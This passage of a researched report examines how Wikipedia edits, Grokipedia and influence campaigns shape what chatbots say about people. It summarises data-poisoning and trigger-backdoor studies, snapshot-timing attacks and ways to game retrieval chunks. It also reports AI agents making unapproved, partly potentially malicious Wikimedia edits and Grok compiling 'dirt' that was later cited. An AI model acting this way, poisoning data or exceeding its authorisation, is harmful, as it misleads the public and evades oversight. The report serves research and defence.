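The second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model's error on a query would change if a given document were missing from the training data. The software trains the model, saves its state at each step, and then works backwards to calculate the change. A document is influential if leaving it out would make the error larger.

For this test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which means they trained the finished model a little further. They used 118 sections from the group's edits and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, for a total of 236 documents. They repeated the process with the documents in five different orders.

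The group's edits made up all ten of the most influential documents for the welfare queries in every run, and four to six of the top ten for the general queries.

To check the estimates, the researchers compared MAGIC's predictions of the effect of leaving out each of five subsets of the documents with the actual effects. The predicted and actual effects had the same order in all ten runs. The paper puts the probability of such a match by chance below 10⁻²³, but five subsets cannot support that figure because they have only 120 possible orders. Ten perfect matches are still good evidence that MAGIC measured what it was meant to.

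The study's weakness is that it compared the edits with random Wikipedia passages. These are seldom about animal welfare, so almost any text on the subject would probably have filled the top ten. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the group's framing from that of the topic, and suggest using welfare text by other writers as a control in future work.

The researchers also considered using the pre-edit articles, but decided against it because the overlap between the two versions would have weakened the contrast. However, a study of an edit campaign needs to compare those two versions, because the campaign replaced one version of an article with another that shared most of its words.

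MAGIC apparently traced the error in predicting the query itself. The paper lists queries such as "Restaurant F animal welfare" without answers. A model that gets better at predicting those words has learned that "animal welfare" often follows a restaurant's name. It could still go on to either praise or criticize the restaurant.

### Which edits had the most influence

The ranking of the edits may be the most useful result for biographies. The edits that repeatedly ranked near the top contained concrete, dated claims. One edit, in the top ten in four of the five runs, described a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint about slow progress. Another, about a politician's record on a state ballot measure on confining farm animals, was in the top ten in three runs.

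Most of the least influential edits were also on politicians' pages, but they contained only brief statements of the politician's position. If the pattern holds more widely, a sentence about what someone did in a particular year will affect a model more than a general remark about their views.

However, the paper does not separate detail from length. A brief statement gives a model fewer words to learn from, so a long but vague section might have done just as well as a concrete one. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after seeing the ranking, and nobody has tested it on new edits.

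### The fine-tuning test

In the third experiment, Brazilek and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 welfare sections and another on the 118 controls. They then measured the perplexity of both copies and the unmodified model on each set of text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.9 | 15.5 |
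| Trained on the group's edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the controls | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper reports that the copy of the model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on welfare text than the copy trained on the controls (8.4 versus 12.4). The reduction is 29% when measured against the unmodified model, because training on the controls made that copy slightly worse.

The abstract calls the welfare text "held-out", which would mean that neither copy had trained on it. The methods section describes no such separation. It says only that the researchers trained on the two sets and then measured how well each model predicted "both text sets". If those were the same sections, the first copy was predicting text it had already seen, and training on almost any text makes a model better at predicting that text.

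Even with fresh text, the test would have measured only how well the model predicts text. A model may get better at predicting a sentence about caged hens and still never mention hens to someone who asks about the restaurant. Brazilek and colleagues say they did not measure what a chatbot says in conversation, and call doing so important future work.

Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who supplied the editing records, and the paper discloses its authors' ties to animal welfare research organizations. It also recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI. None of this is a reason to doubt the figures, and the researchers offer supporting data on request, but a replication by people with no stake in the result would be valuable.

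### An experiment with a closer control

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026) has two of the things missing from the Wikipedia study, a control on the same topic and a measure of the model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 2 13b, on additional Chinese text and then asked it about China's leaders and political institutions.

Waight and colleagues used three sets of documents: news articles that the government had scripted, other news from state-controlled media matched to the first set by topic and date, and a random sample of Chinese web text. Each version of the model then got the same English-language post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to answer questions helpfully.

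After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favorable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web text said it was, while the version trained on scripted news said China is a democracy.

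The matched articles covered similar events, so the scripted ones must have had a larger effect partly because of how they presented those events. This is good evidence that slanted text can change a model's answers, which is the fourth link in the chain from an edit to a chatbot's answer.

But 6,400 articles is far more than most edit campaigns produce. Waight and colleagues also trained the model on them in a concentrated batch after its main training, which had included little Chinese. They got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they caution that they cannot know how closely their experiment resembles how companies train their models. To adapt the design to Wikipedia, researchers could add articles from before a campaign to one copy of a large body of ordinary text and the edited versions to another, train a copy of the same model on each, and compare the answers.

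### How much a developer's mixture contains

The dose of edited text matters because a commercial model trains on trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, and this dilutes the edits. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits would be only two to five times more diluted in a frontier model than in their own small model. A frontier model might train on 15 trillion tokens, but they assume its developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and show it to the model three times. Dividing 15 trillion by nine, and then by the one trillion tokens they assume for their small model, gives a dilution of 1.7 times, slightly below their final range.

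This is the wrong comparison for the frontier model, because the experiment measured the effect of the edits in a set of 236 documents, half of them edited, rather than in a trillion tokens of training. If the 118 edited sections average 300 tokens each, they would supply about one token in 47 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, even with the ninefold allowance. Their share would be more than 20 million times smaller than in the experiment.

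A fall in share need not reduce influence by the same factor. The paper also reasonably points out that press releases and trade magazines repeat many of the facts in the edits. But this repetition makes the edits themselves less important, since a model trained on several news reports about a broken promise has less to learn from the Wikipedia version.

The estimate also assumes that every known training mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, which used to be nearly true. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* gives Wikipedia's share of two older training sets, the Pile and the one used for BERT, an influential Google model from 2018. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025), two reports on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, give recent figures.

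| Training mixture | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|
| BERT | Over 75% of words |
| The Pile | 1.5% |
| OLMo 2 | About 0.1% of tokens, with Wikibooks |
| Olmo 3 | 0.04% of tokens, with Wikibooks |

Encyclopedic text's share of training data has fallen mainly because developers now add so much other text. Olmo 3's developers gave encyclopedic text almost no extra weight. They cut it from 3.69 billion available tokens to 2.51 billion, and cut their data as a whole by a similar proportion.

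Other developers have made different choices. *Dolma* (2024), which describes another open dataset, reports tests of several mixtures, including one with Wikipedia at double weight. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedias with news and articles in a row for minor categories.

These figures leave out the many copies of Wikipedia articles in web crawls. Most commercial developers also keep their training mixtures secret, and some may give Wikipedia much more weight. Olmo 3's developers say that small but valuable sources may be more useful in a later, shorter stage of training, where each document would count for more. Still, 0.04% is a better starting point than assuming that Wikipedia gets extra weight.

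*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a training mixture for small experimental models in which Wikipedia supplies 6% of the tokens, about 140 times its share in Olmo 3. Results from research models like these can be misleading, because an edit could easily have a large effect on them and no visible effect on a larger model.

Olmo 3's data mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 2.51 billion come from 4.24 million encyclopedic documents. The average article has about 590 tokens, or one in ten billion of the mixture. The sentence about the auditors in Odile Farrant's biography, at roughly 15 tokens, would supply one in 400 billion.

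### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

For some purposes, the number of documents matters far more than their share of the training text, even when that share is tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models proportionally more training text and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's text.

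Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone uses the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

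The 250-document result can't be assumed to apply to edit campaigns, even those that exceed that number, such as the one in which David Woodard's promoters created 335 articles. The result concerns a trigger phrase, and learning to respond to one is very different from learning what to say about a named person.

The trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so no other text shows it followed by anything but gibberish. Adding billions of ordinary documents does not change that, which probably explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. A person's name, however, also appears in news stories, official records and articles about other people. A larger training set usually has more of these, so the number of slanted documents needed to change how a model describes the person may well grow with it.

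The desired result is also different. Gibberish is easy to detect, and the attacker wants it only after a phrase that ordinary users never type. Someone who wants a model to describe a politician as corrupt needs that description to appear in reply to ordinary questions worded in many different ways. Campaign editors may also want only a small change, such as making "controversial" somewhat more likely to appear before a name.

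Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) is closer to an edit campaign, because one of its attacks needs no trigger. The researchers planted text that favored one side of a comparison, such as one product over another. Even after post-training, the models favored that side when answering new questions. According to Souly and colleagues, the attackers controlled 0.1% of the training data. That share of OLMo 2's training data would be about as much text as all of Wikipedia.

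### Repetition and paraphrase

Researchers have also measured how many documents it takes to make a model accept a false statement. In one test in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), they trained Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model treated the facts as true 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500.

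*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each, before their answers matched a false fact, and more when the fact was less plausible. The two sets of numbers are hard to compare because the researchers used different facts and tests. But a single document did little in the other study and was far below the usual requirement in this one, even though these models trained on the false documents in a concentrated form.

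*Believe It or Not* also tested whether the documents have to differ from each other. The total amount of training stayed the same, but the number of distinct documents was cut from 40,000 to 2,000, so the model saw each one more often. This worked fairly well for plausible facts, although the belief rate for one of them fell from 80% to 50%. Repeating the same text can therefore produce much of the effect, but varying the wording can add to it.

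*Layer of Truth* (2025) compares a model's exposure to repeated misinformation to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. Each repetition can shift the model's weights further in the same direction.

Circular sourcing is more important for training than simple copying. If 50 websites copy a Wikipedia article word for word, deduplication software may remove many of the copies. If an editor adds one sentence to the article and ten journalists each put its claim into their own words, the software will probably keep all ten stories, and the model will be trained on the claim in ten different contexts.

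Most of these experiments used false statements, which other text in the training data may contradict. A true but selective sentence, like the one about Farrant, would not be contradicted in this way, so it may need fewer repetitions to influence a model, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Why little-known people are more exposed

A handful of documents may make up most of the training data about an obscure person. Suppose a training set has 50,000 documents about a senator and eight about Farrant. If six documents in each group are copies of the person's Wikipedia article, the copies make up 0.012% of the documents about the senator and 75% of those about Farrant.

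Research on state media also shows that a source can make up a small share of a dataset but a much larger share of the text on one subject or in one language. Waight and colleagues found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a language with little other text online.

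The same scarcity also limits what a model learns. If eight documents mention Farrant and only two include the audit, a model may learn nothing about the audit. The 75% figure therefore overstates the risk that pretraining poses to an unknown councillor, though a chatbot that searches the web can still find the article.

Moderately well-known people are probably the most exposed. A regional politician or a mid-career academic may have enough coverage for a model to learn who they are, but writers who started from the Wikipedia article may have produced much of it. Claims from an edit campaign on that article could then reach the model in several wordings, with little independent text to offset them.

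### Edits timed to a snapshot

Even a short-lived edit can enter the training data if it is on the page when the software takes a snapshot. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia made its snapshots on a predictable schedule, so someone could in principle change an article shortly before the software copied it.

The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought it would be unethical. They used past edits and the usual speed of reverts to estimate that well-timed changes could have entered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the estimate for the most vulnerable was about 25%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

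These percentages account only for timing. Nobody could make so many edits unnoticed, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and would soon block anyone who tried. But a person who wanted to change one biography would need only one edit, and could try again before the next snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses and told the Wikimedia Foundation about the problem before publishing. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a while and apply any reverts trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

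A delay of that kind works against vandalism because someone usually notices it within hours. It would not have helped with the deletions from AGRA's page, which lasted for years. The timing attack, like the poisoning experiments with triggers, concerns what gets into the training data. An edit that appears briefly in one snapshot adds a single document, and the tests of false facts suggest that a single document usually has little effect.

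### How old copies outlive a correction

Text that stays on a page can end up in many training documents because snapshots and web crawls copy it repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues found that training sets contain versions of the same Wikipedia article from many different years. They also noticed that cleaning a dataset can make this worse.

Cheng and colleagues compared models trained on the Pile, which deliberately includes three copies of its Wikipedia snapshot, with models trained on a deduplicated version without the extra copies. The models trained on the deduplicated version matched Wikipedia text from an earlier period, because older versions of articles from web crawls had more influence. A developer who wants a model to reflect corrected articles may therefore have to give the newest snapshot extra weight.

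A model trained on both an old and a new version of a fact may learn both and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested this with 8,746 changes of office-holder recorded in Wikidata, such as a new prime minister, chief executive or football coach. They compared the probabilities that four small open models assigned to the old and new names.

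The models favored the old name in slightly more than half of all cases, often because they had not learned the new one well. Among the cases where they could produce the new name, they still defaulted to the old one in 4% to 10%, depending on the model. Putting a date before the question led them to give the new name in 61% to 81% of the cases where they had defaulted to the old one.

This remedy works because both names were once correct, and a date identifies the period the question is about. It would probably not help someone whose biography once contained a false accusation, because the accusation was never correct and deleting it leaves no new statement for the model to learn in its place.

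Models sometimes recall new information better than the information it replaced. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on questions about replaced medical guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on questions about current ones. One likely reason is that doctors, hospitals and journals restate a new guideline in their own words, so the model trains on many documents that contain it.

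Corrections to a biography are rarely repeated elsewhere. When a volunteer removes a false accusation against a politician from Wikipedia, copies of the old text remain and no new text contradicts them. If a newspaper reports that the accusation was false and other publications repeat the report, a later model can learn from those articles.

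## What chatbots take from reference sites when they search

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up an edit without the long wait for retraining, but whether the edit reaches its answer depends on how it searches and which sites it uses.

### From a question to a citation

Suppose a resident of Wexcombe asks a chatbot whether Odile Farrant is a good councillor. The chatbot may answer without searching the web. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports data from Ahrefs, a marketing software company, in which ChatGPT skipped the search for most answers to free users who weren't logged in, so a live Wikipedia edit couldn't affect those answers.

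If the system searches, the model turns the question into one or more queries, such as "Odile Farrant councillor" or "Odile Farrant controversy". A search engine then ranks pages for each query, and the second query favors critical pages. A Wikipedia article usually ranks high for a person's name because its title matches and many sites link to it. If the person is an obscure councillor, few other pages compete with the article.

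Next, the software chooses passages. Many systems split each page into chunks of up to a few hundred words, convert each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the chunks closest to the query. If the auditors' criticism and their clearance of Farrant's committee fall into different chunks, the model may receive only one of them. An editor can therefore remove a denial from a chatbot's answer by moving it from the paragraph with the accusation to the end of the article, even though anyone who reads the whole article would still find it. Moving criticism down the page works less well when someone asks about it directly, because a question like "Was Farrant's committee ever audited?" will match the right chunk wherever it is.

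Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages and adds links. It may combine information from three pages in one sentence and link to only one of them, or link to a page it hardly used.

### How fast an edit or a revert appears

Suppose an editor adds a false claim to Farrant's article at 9:00 and another editor reverts it at 9:40. A chatbot that fetches the live page can repeat the claim only during those 40 minutes.

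A chatbot that relies on a stored index, refreshed once a day, will probably miss the claim, because the chance that the refresh falls within those 40 minutes is about 2.8%. If it does, the claim stays in the index for 24 hours. The average exposure is therefore 40 minutes in both cases. But for the person in the article, a small risk of a full day's exposure is quite different from a certain 40 minutes, especially on the day before an election.

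Companies generally don't say how often they refresh their copies of a page, and a chatbot may use the live page for one question and a stored copy for the next. Whether the page is live or stored hardly matters when a campaign is long. The rewritten text on Amish Shah's page stayed up for two and a half weeks, long enough for almost any index to copy it.

### What the data agreements provide

The Wikimedia Foundation's paid agreements with AI companies can shorten the delay. Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse its text if they credit it and share adapted versions on the same terms, so Wikimedia Enterprise customers pay for reliable delivery rather than permission. A company that takes the live stream of changes can update its copy moments after someone makes an edit or reverts one.

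The service can also supply a score that estimates how likely editors are to revert a new version. A company could use this score to hold back suspicious edits. That would probably catch a crude insult but not a deletion that looks like routine maintenance, as the one on AGRA's page did.

The Foundation wants these agreements because automated downloads have raised its costs and it has lost visitors. It blames an 8% fall in 2025 partly on AI products that answer questions without sending people to Wikipedia. The agreements give customers no control over the articles, which volunteers write.

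### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems. Wikipedia was the most cited website in each of the three systems they compared most closely. It appeared in 81% of ordinary Google results pages and in 49% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with web search turned on. For AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, the figure was 28%. Google produced an overview for 57.8% of the queries. If the 28% is a share of all queries, Wikipedia appeared in nearly half of the overviews, about the same share as in GPT-4o-mini's answers.

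These figures probably overstate Wikipedia's role. The queries came from Natural Questions, a Google dataset that includes only questions for which a Wikipedia page ranked among the top five search results. The queries also date from around 2018, so none are about recent scandals or candidates.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was again the most cited website, but with only 3.6% of all citations across ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. This result is closer to the previous one than it looks, because it is a share of all citations rather than a share of answers. The four systems cited between seven and fifteen sources per answer, so 3.6% of citations would put Wikipedia in at most about one answer in three.

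Even the number of links per answer varies greatly between studies. The second row below comes from *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) and the third from *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026).

| Questions | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 on politics, health and the environment | 14.7 | 7.9 | 7.3 (Gemini) |
| About 600 prompts | 6.9 | 16.4 | 12.1 (AI Overviews) |
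| 651 queries, June to September 2026 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 10.1 (Gemini) |

Perplexity averaged 16 citations per answer in one study and gave none in 96% of its answers in another. The researchers presumably used different versions or settings. They also asked about different things. In a third study, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, which suggests that the questions were about products and services. None of these studies focused on living people, so there is no good estimate of how often a chatbot cites Wikipedia when someone asks about a local politician.

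Researchers often query a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, because this is easier to automate than the public chatbot. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than the same pages. Huang and colleagues used the API for OpenAI's model, so their result is better evidence of how much such systems rely on Wikipedia in general than of which article a ChatGPT user would have seen.

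### What a citation count leaves out

A link shows that the system offered a page as a source, but not how much of the answer came from it. Huang and colleagues tried to measure this by breaking answers into single factual statements and using software to estimate whether any passage in each cited page supported them. Wikipedia pages supported more of the statements than the average cited page did, by 2.6 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 5.4 for Google's overviews. Reddit and similar forums were 22 points below the average in Google's overviews, so Google linked to these discussions but used little of their content.

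The method favors long pages, because a page with more passages has more chances to match a statement. When the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking the best match, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Page length may also explain some of Wikipedia's advantage. A match also doesn't show where a statement came from, since a newspaper and a Wikipedia article may both contain it.

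Citation counts also miss influence that leaves no link to the reference site. A chatbot may cite a newspaper profile whose writer relied on Wikipedia, or repeat something it learned in pretraining. And a link to an article does not show which version the chatbot read.

Users seldom check the sources. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. The summary's wording therefore matters a lot, and it tends to be less cautious when a system searches. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search and 1.5% with it. Huang and colleagues say that confident language survived, but words of certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%. Having a source can also be a good reason to hedge less. The researchers did not test whether the answers dropped an "allegedly" that was in the source,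 which is what someone facing an accusation would most want to know.

### Grokipedia as a second source

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, the Cornell Tech analysis, collected nearly all of them within days and compared them with Wikipedia. Some 56% carried a notice saying that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and the text of these was usually very close to the original. Even an article without the notice, on an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". If a typo could pass into Grokipedia, so could a slanted sentence, and it could remain there after Wikipedia's editors had fixed their own page.

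Grokipedia rewrote other articles much more heavily, especially biographies and those on politics and history. Across the site, 5.5% of articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations, so more of them would cite a bad source even if both sites had the same standards. But a larger share of Grokipedia's citations also went to sources that Wikipedia rates generally unreliable, 5.4% compared with 2.9% for Wikipedia. An independent set of reliability scores showed a similar difference. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, but the research was independent of it, according to the paper.

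Triedman and Mantzarlis also found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited domains. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in matched articles, but found that academic and news sources made up a smaller share on Grokipedia. That share is probably the better measure for a reader of those articles, because a list of top domains leaves out the thousands of less-cited ones.

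Reference sites emphasize different things in politicians' biographies. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that the introduction to Grokipedia's article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state" in 2023. Jayapal apologized the next day. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspected that Grokipedia gives controversies more prominence in general, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

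Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats, because the most liberal politicians' biographies read as further left on Grokipedia. For a given difference in politicians' voting records, the apparent author's politics shifted about twice as much on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The study measured tone, not accuracy, and longer accounts of politicians' own positions might produce the same pattern.

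*LLMpedia* (2026) found one entry that confused a politician with a basketball player and another that blended three people. The researcher Renée DiResta says Grokipedia's original entry on her falsely claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

Grokipedia readers can only suggest edits, which xAI's model Grok accepts or rejects. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Updates resumed in late September, according to Alexandra Monakhova of the Russian business site RB.RU. For about five months, people could not get false claims in their entries corrected through the site.

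DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people made 42.6% of the suggestions submitted by humans. A persistent campaigner on Grokipedia needs a model's approval and does not have to outlast other volunteers. Before the freeze, the model approved about three quarters of suggested factual updates, usually within minutes. The public log is unreliable because a mass rewrite in March relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, though their text apparently stayed in the articles.

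Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reported citations in ChatGPT, Perplexity and several Google and Microsoft products, but described the site as a minor source. In an analysis published in March 2026, Ahrefs counted about 356,000 Grokipedia citations in AI answers, about 1.4% of Wikipedia's roughly 25 million. Grokipedia's share of citations could be much higher for a person whom Wikipedia doesn't cover.

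### Reference sites planned for chatbots

An edit to Wikipedia lasts only if other editors leave it in place. Someone who owns a reference site can decide what stays on it, but has to get search engines and chatbots to use the site.

Baker and Bengani's Bloomberg report, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026), describes plans to do this on a large scale. It draws on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. One proposal, dated April 14, 2026, was to clone Wikipedia for an audience in Armenia, which was to vote on June 7. The operators would track which pages attracted readers and add their own material to them, including invented crimes attributed to a leading politician. The copied articles would presumably have made the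 site look ordinary.

A planning document for Germany said the project had created 200,000 web pages. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles and using them to "train" six AI platforms. What "train" meant is unclear, since an outsider can't train a company's chatbot directly. The firm may have meant publishing pages for crawlers to collect, or feeding articles to chatbots in conversation.

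Bloomberg confirmed that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed, and almost all had used the same Russian internet address. It also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia that were created in January and later suspended by their hosting company. European officials and researchers thought the files were genuine, although most lacked the agency's logo. The agency did not respond to Bloomberg.

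None of this shows that a chatbot repeated the invented crimes or that voters saw them. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won the election decisively despite Russian efforts to spread false stories about him. The firm also had a reason to exaggerate in its proposals, because it was asking officials for money. A figure such as 200,000 pages is the firm's own claim, unverified until someone finds the pages. Ruwiki, the openly Russian copy of Wikipedia, is better documented, but its text isn't evidence of what chatbots say either.

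### The Pravda network and its disputed reach

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. It has few human readers, so researchers suspected that its operators were publishing for search engines and AI models.

In *Exposing Pravda*, Châtelet (2025) investigated how the Pravda network used both Wikipedia and chatbots. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, where Châtelet works, and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted about 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, mostly Russian and Ukrainian. Editors may have added many of them without knowing what the sites were, since a Pravda page can look like an ordinary news story. A link could still make the network look more respectable to readers or lead software to rank it higher.

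In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network 33% of the time. It tested 15 claims, using some prompts that assumed the claim was true and others that asked for help spreading it. The result shows how chatbots respond to such prompts, but not how often ordinary users receive such answers. A chatbot could also have picked up the same claims from Russian state media.

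Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year. In their tests of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. These references tended to appear when questions were about claims that few reliable publications had covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage explained the citations better than successful manipulation of the models did. However, a network could look for such gaps. The study used a small set of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

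Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots before the midterms. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Chatbots can cite these sites even when no foreign network or false claim is involved. A little-known candidate may have more coverage from such sites than from real newspapers.

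### When models write the reference pages

Text written by models also fills gaps in coverage, and chatbots then use some of it as a source. Someone on X asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok produced a list and described some of it as solid and some as speculative. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited this public conversation for a sentence about how a food contamination scandal affected trust in Belgian institutions. The scandal broke before Verhofstadt took office. Grokipedia contained 1,050 links to shared conversations with Grok.

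A chatbot that finds the Grokipedia article may cite it without showing that the claim began as another chatbot's answer to a request for damaging information. This is circular sourcing in which no journalist repeats the claim. Each step has happened separately, but nobody appears to have traced a single claim from one model through a reference site and back into an answer.

The loop can also undo a correction. An editor might ask a chatbot to draft a better biography of Farrant, and the model might repeat a claim it learned from an old version of the article, which volunteers removed years ago. If the editor pastes in the draft, the claim returns to Wikipedia as new text. The chatbot may also invent a plausible citation for it.

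Researchers at Princeton estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit their own text or translate from another language edition. The rule does not cover other editions, where volunteers already struggle to check machine-translated stubs like those about David Woodard. It is also hard to enforce. Software now warns editors who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot, but they can avoid the warning by retyping the text, and readers may not be able to tell that a good model wrote it.

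AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also edit Wikipedia without a human pasting anything. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found unapproved edits on its sites by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. None appeared on pages that general readers see, and almost all were tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that a few were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

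Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the agents tried to change what Wikipedia says about anyone. The Foundation worries that future agents could make misleading edits faster than volunteers can find and revert them. Wikipedia requires bots to be disclosed and approved before they edit, and these agents were neither.

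## Audits of what models say about living people and organizations

Researchers audit chatbots by putting many questions to one or more models and grading the answers, because the links under an answer don't show whether it is right. The grades depend on what the auditor treats as the truth. An auditor who uses Wikipedia as the answer key will mark a chatbot correct for repeating a slanted Wikipedia biography.

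### Journalists grade the news

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits. The EBU and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, who asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" in 14 languages. According to DW (2025), journalists judged about 3,000 answers using their own expertise and professional sources, without knowing which assistant had written them.

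They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. So at least 25% of all answers, more than half of the faulty ones, had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

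The companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The graders worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants use, which may have made them stricter about attribution than ordinary readers. They judged whether answers were right but did not trace mistakes to their sources, so a wrong statement about a minister could have come from Wikipedia or an old news story, or had no source at all.

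A smaller test from August 2026 had better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and researchers from NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots handled the questions well, but some of the AI summaries that search engines place above their results did less well. Chatbots have probably improved since NewsGuard's March 2025 test, in which they repeated a Russian network's false claims a third of the time, but the improvement is hard to measure because the two tests used different questions.

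Thirty questions are too few to find rare errors reliably. If a chatbot falsely accused someone in one answer out of 50, a test of that size would miss it more than half the time. An auditor would need about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. The NPR questions were also about stories that fact-checkers already knew to be false. A chatbot could answer all of them correctly and still give a true but lopsided account of a politician's career.

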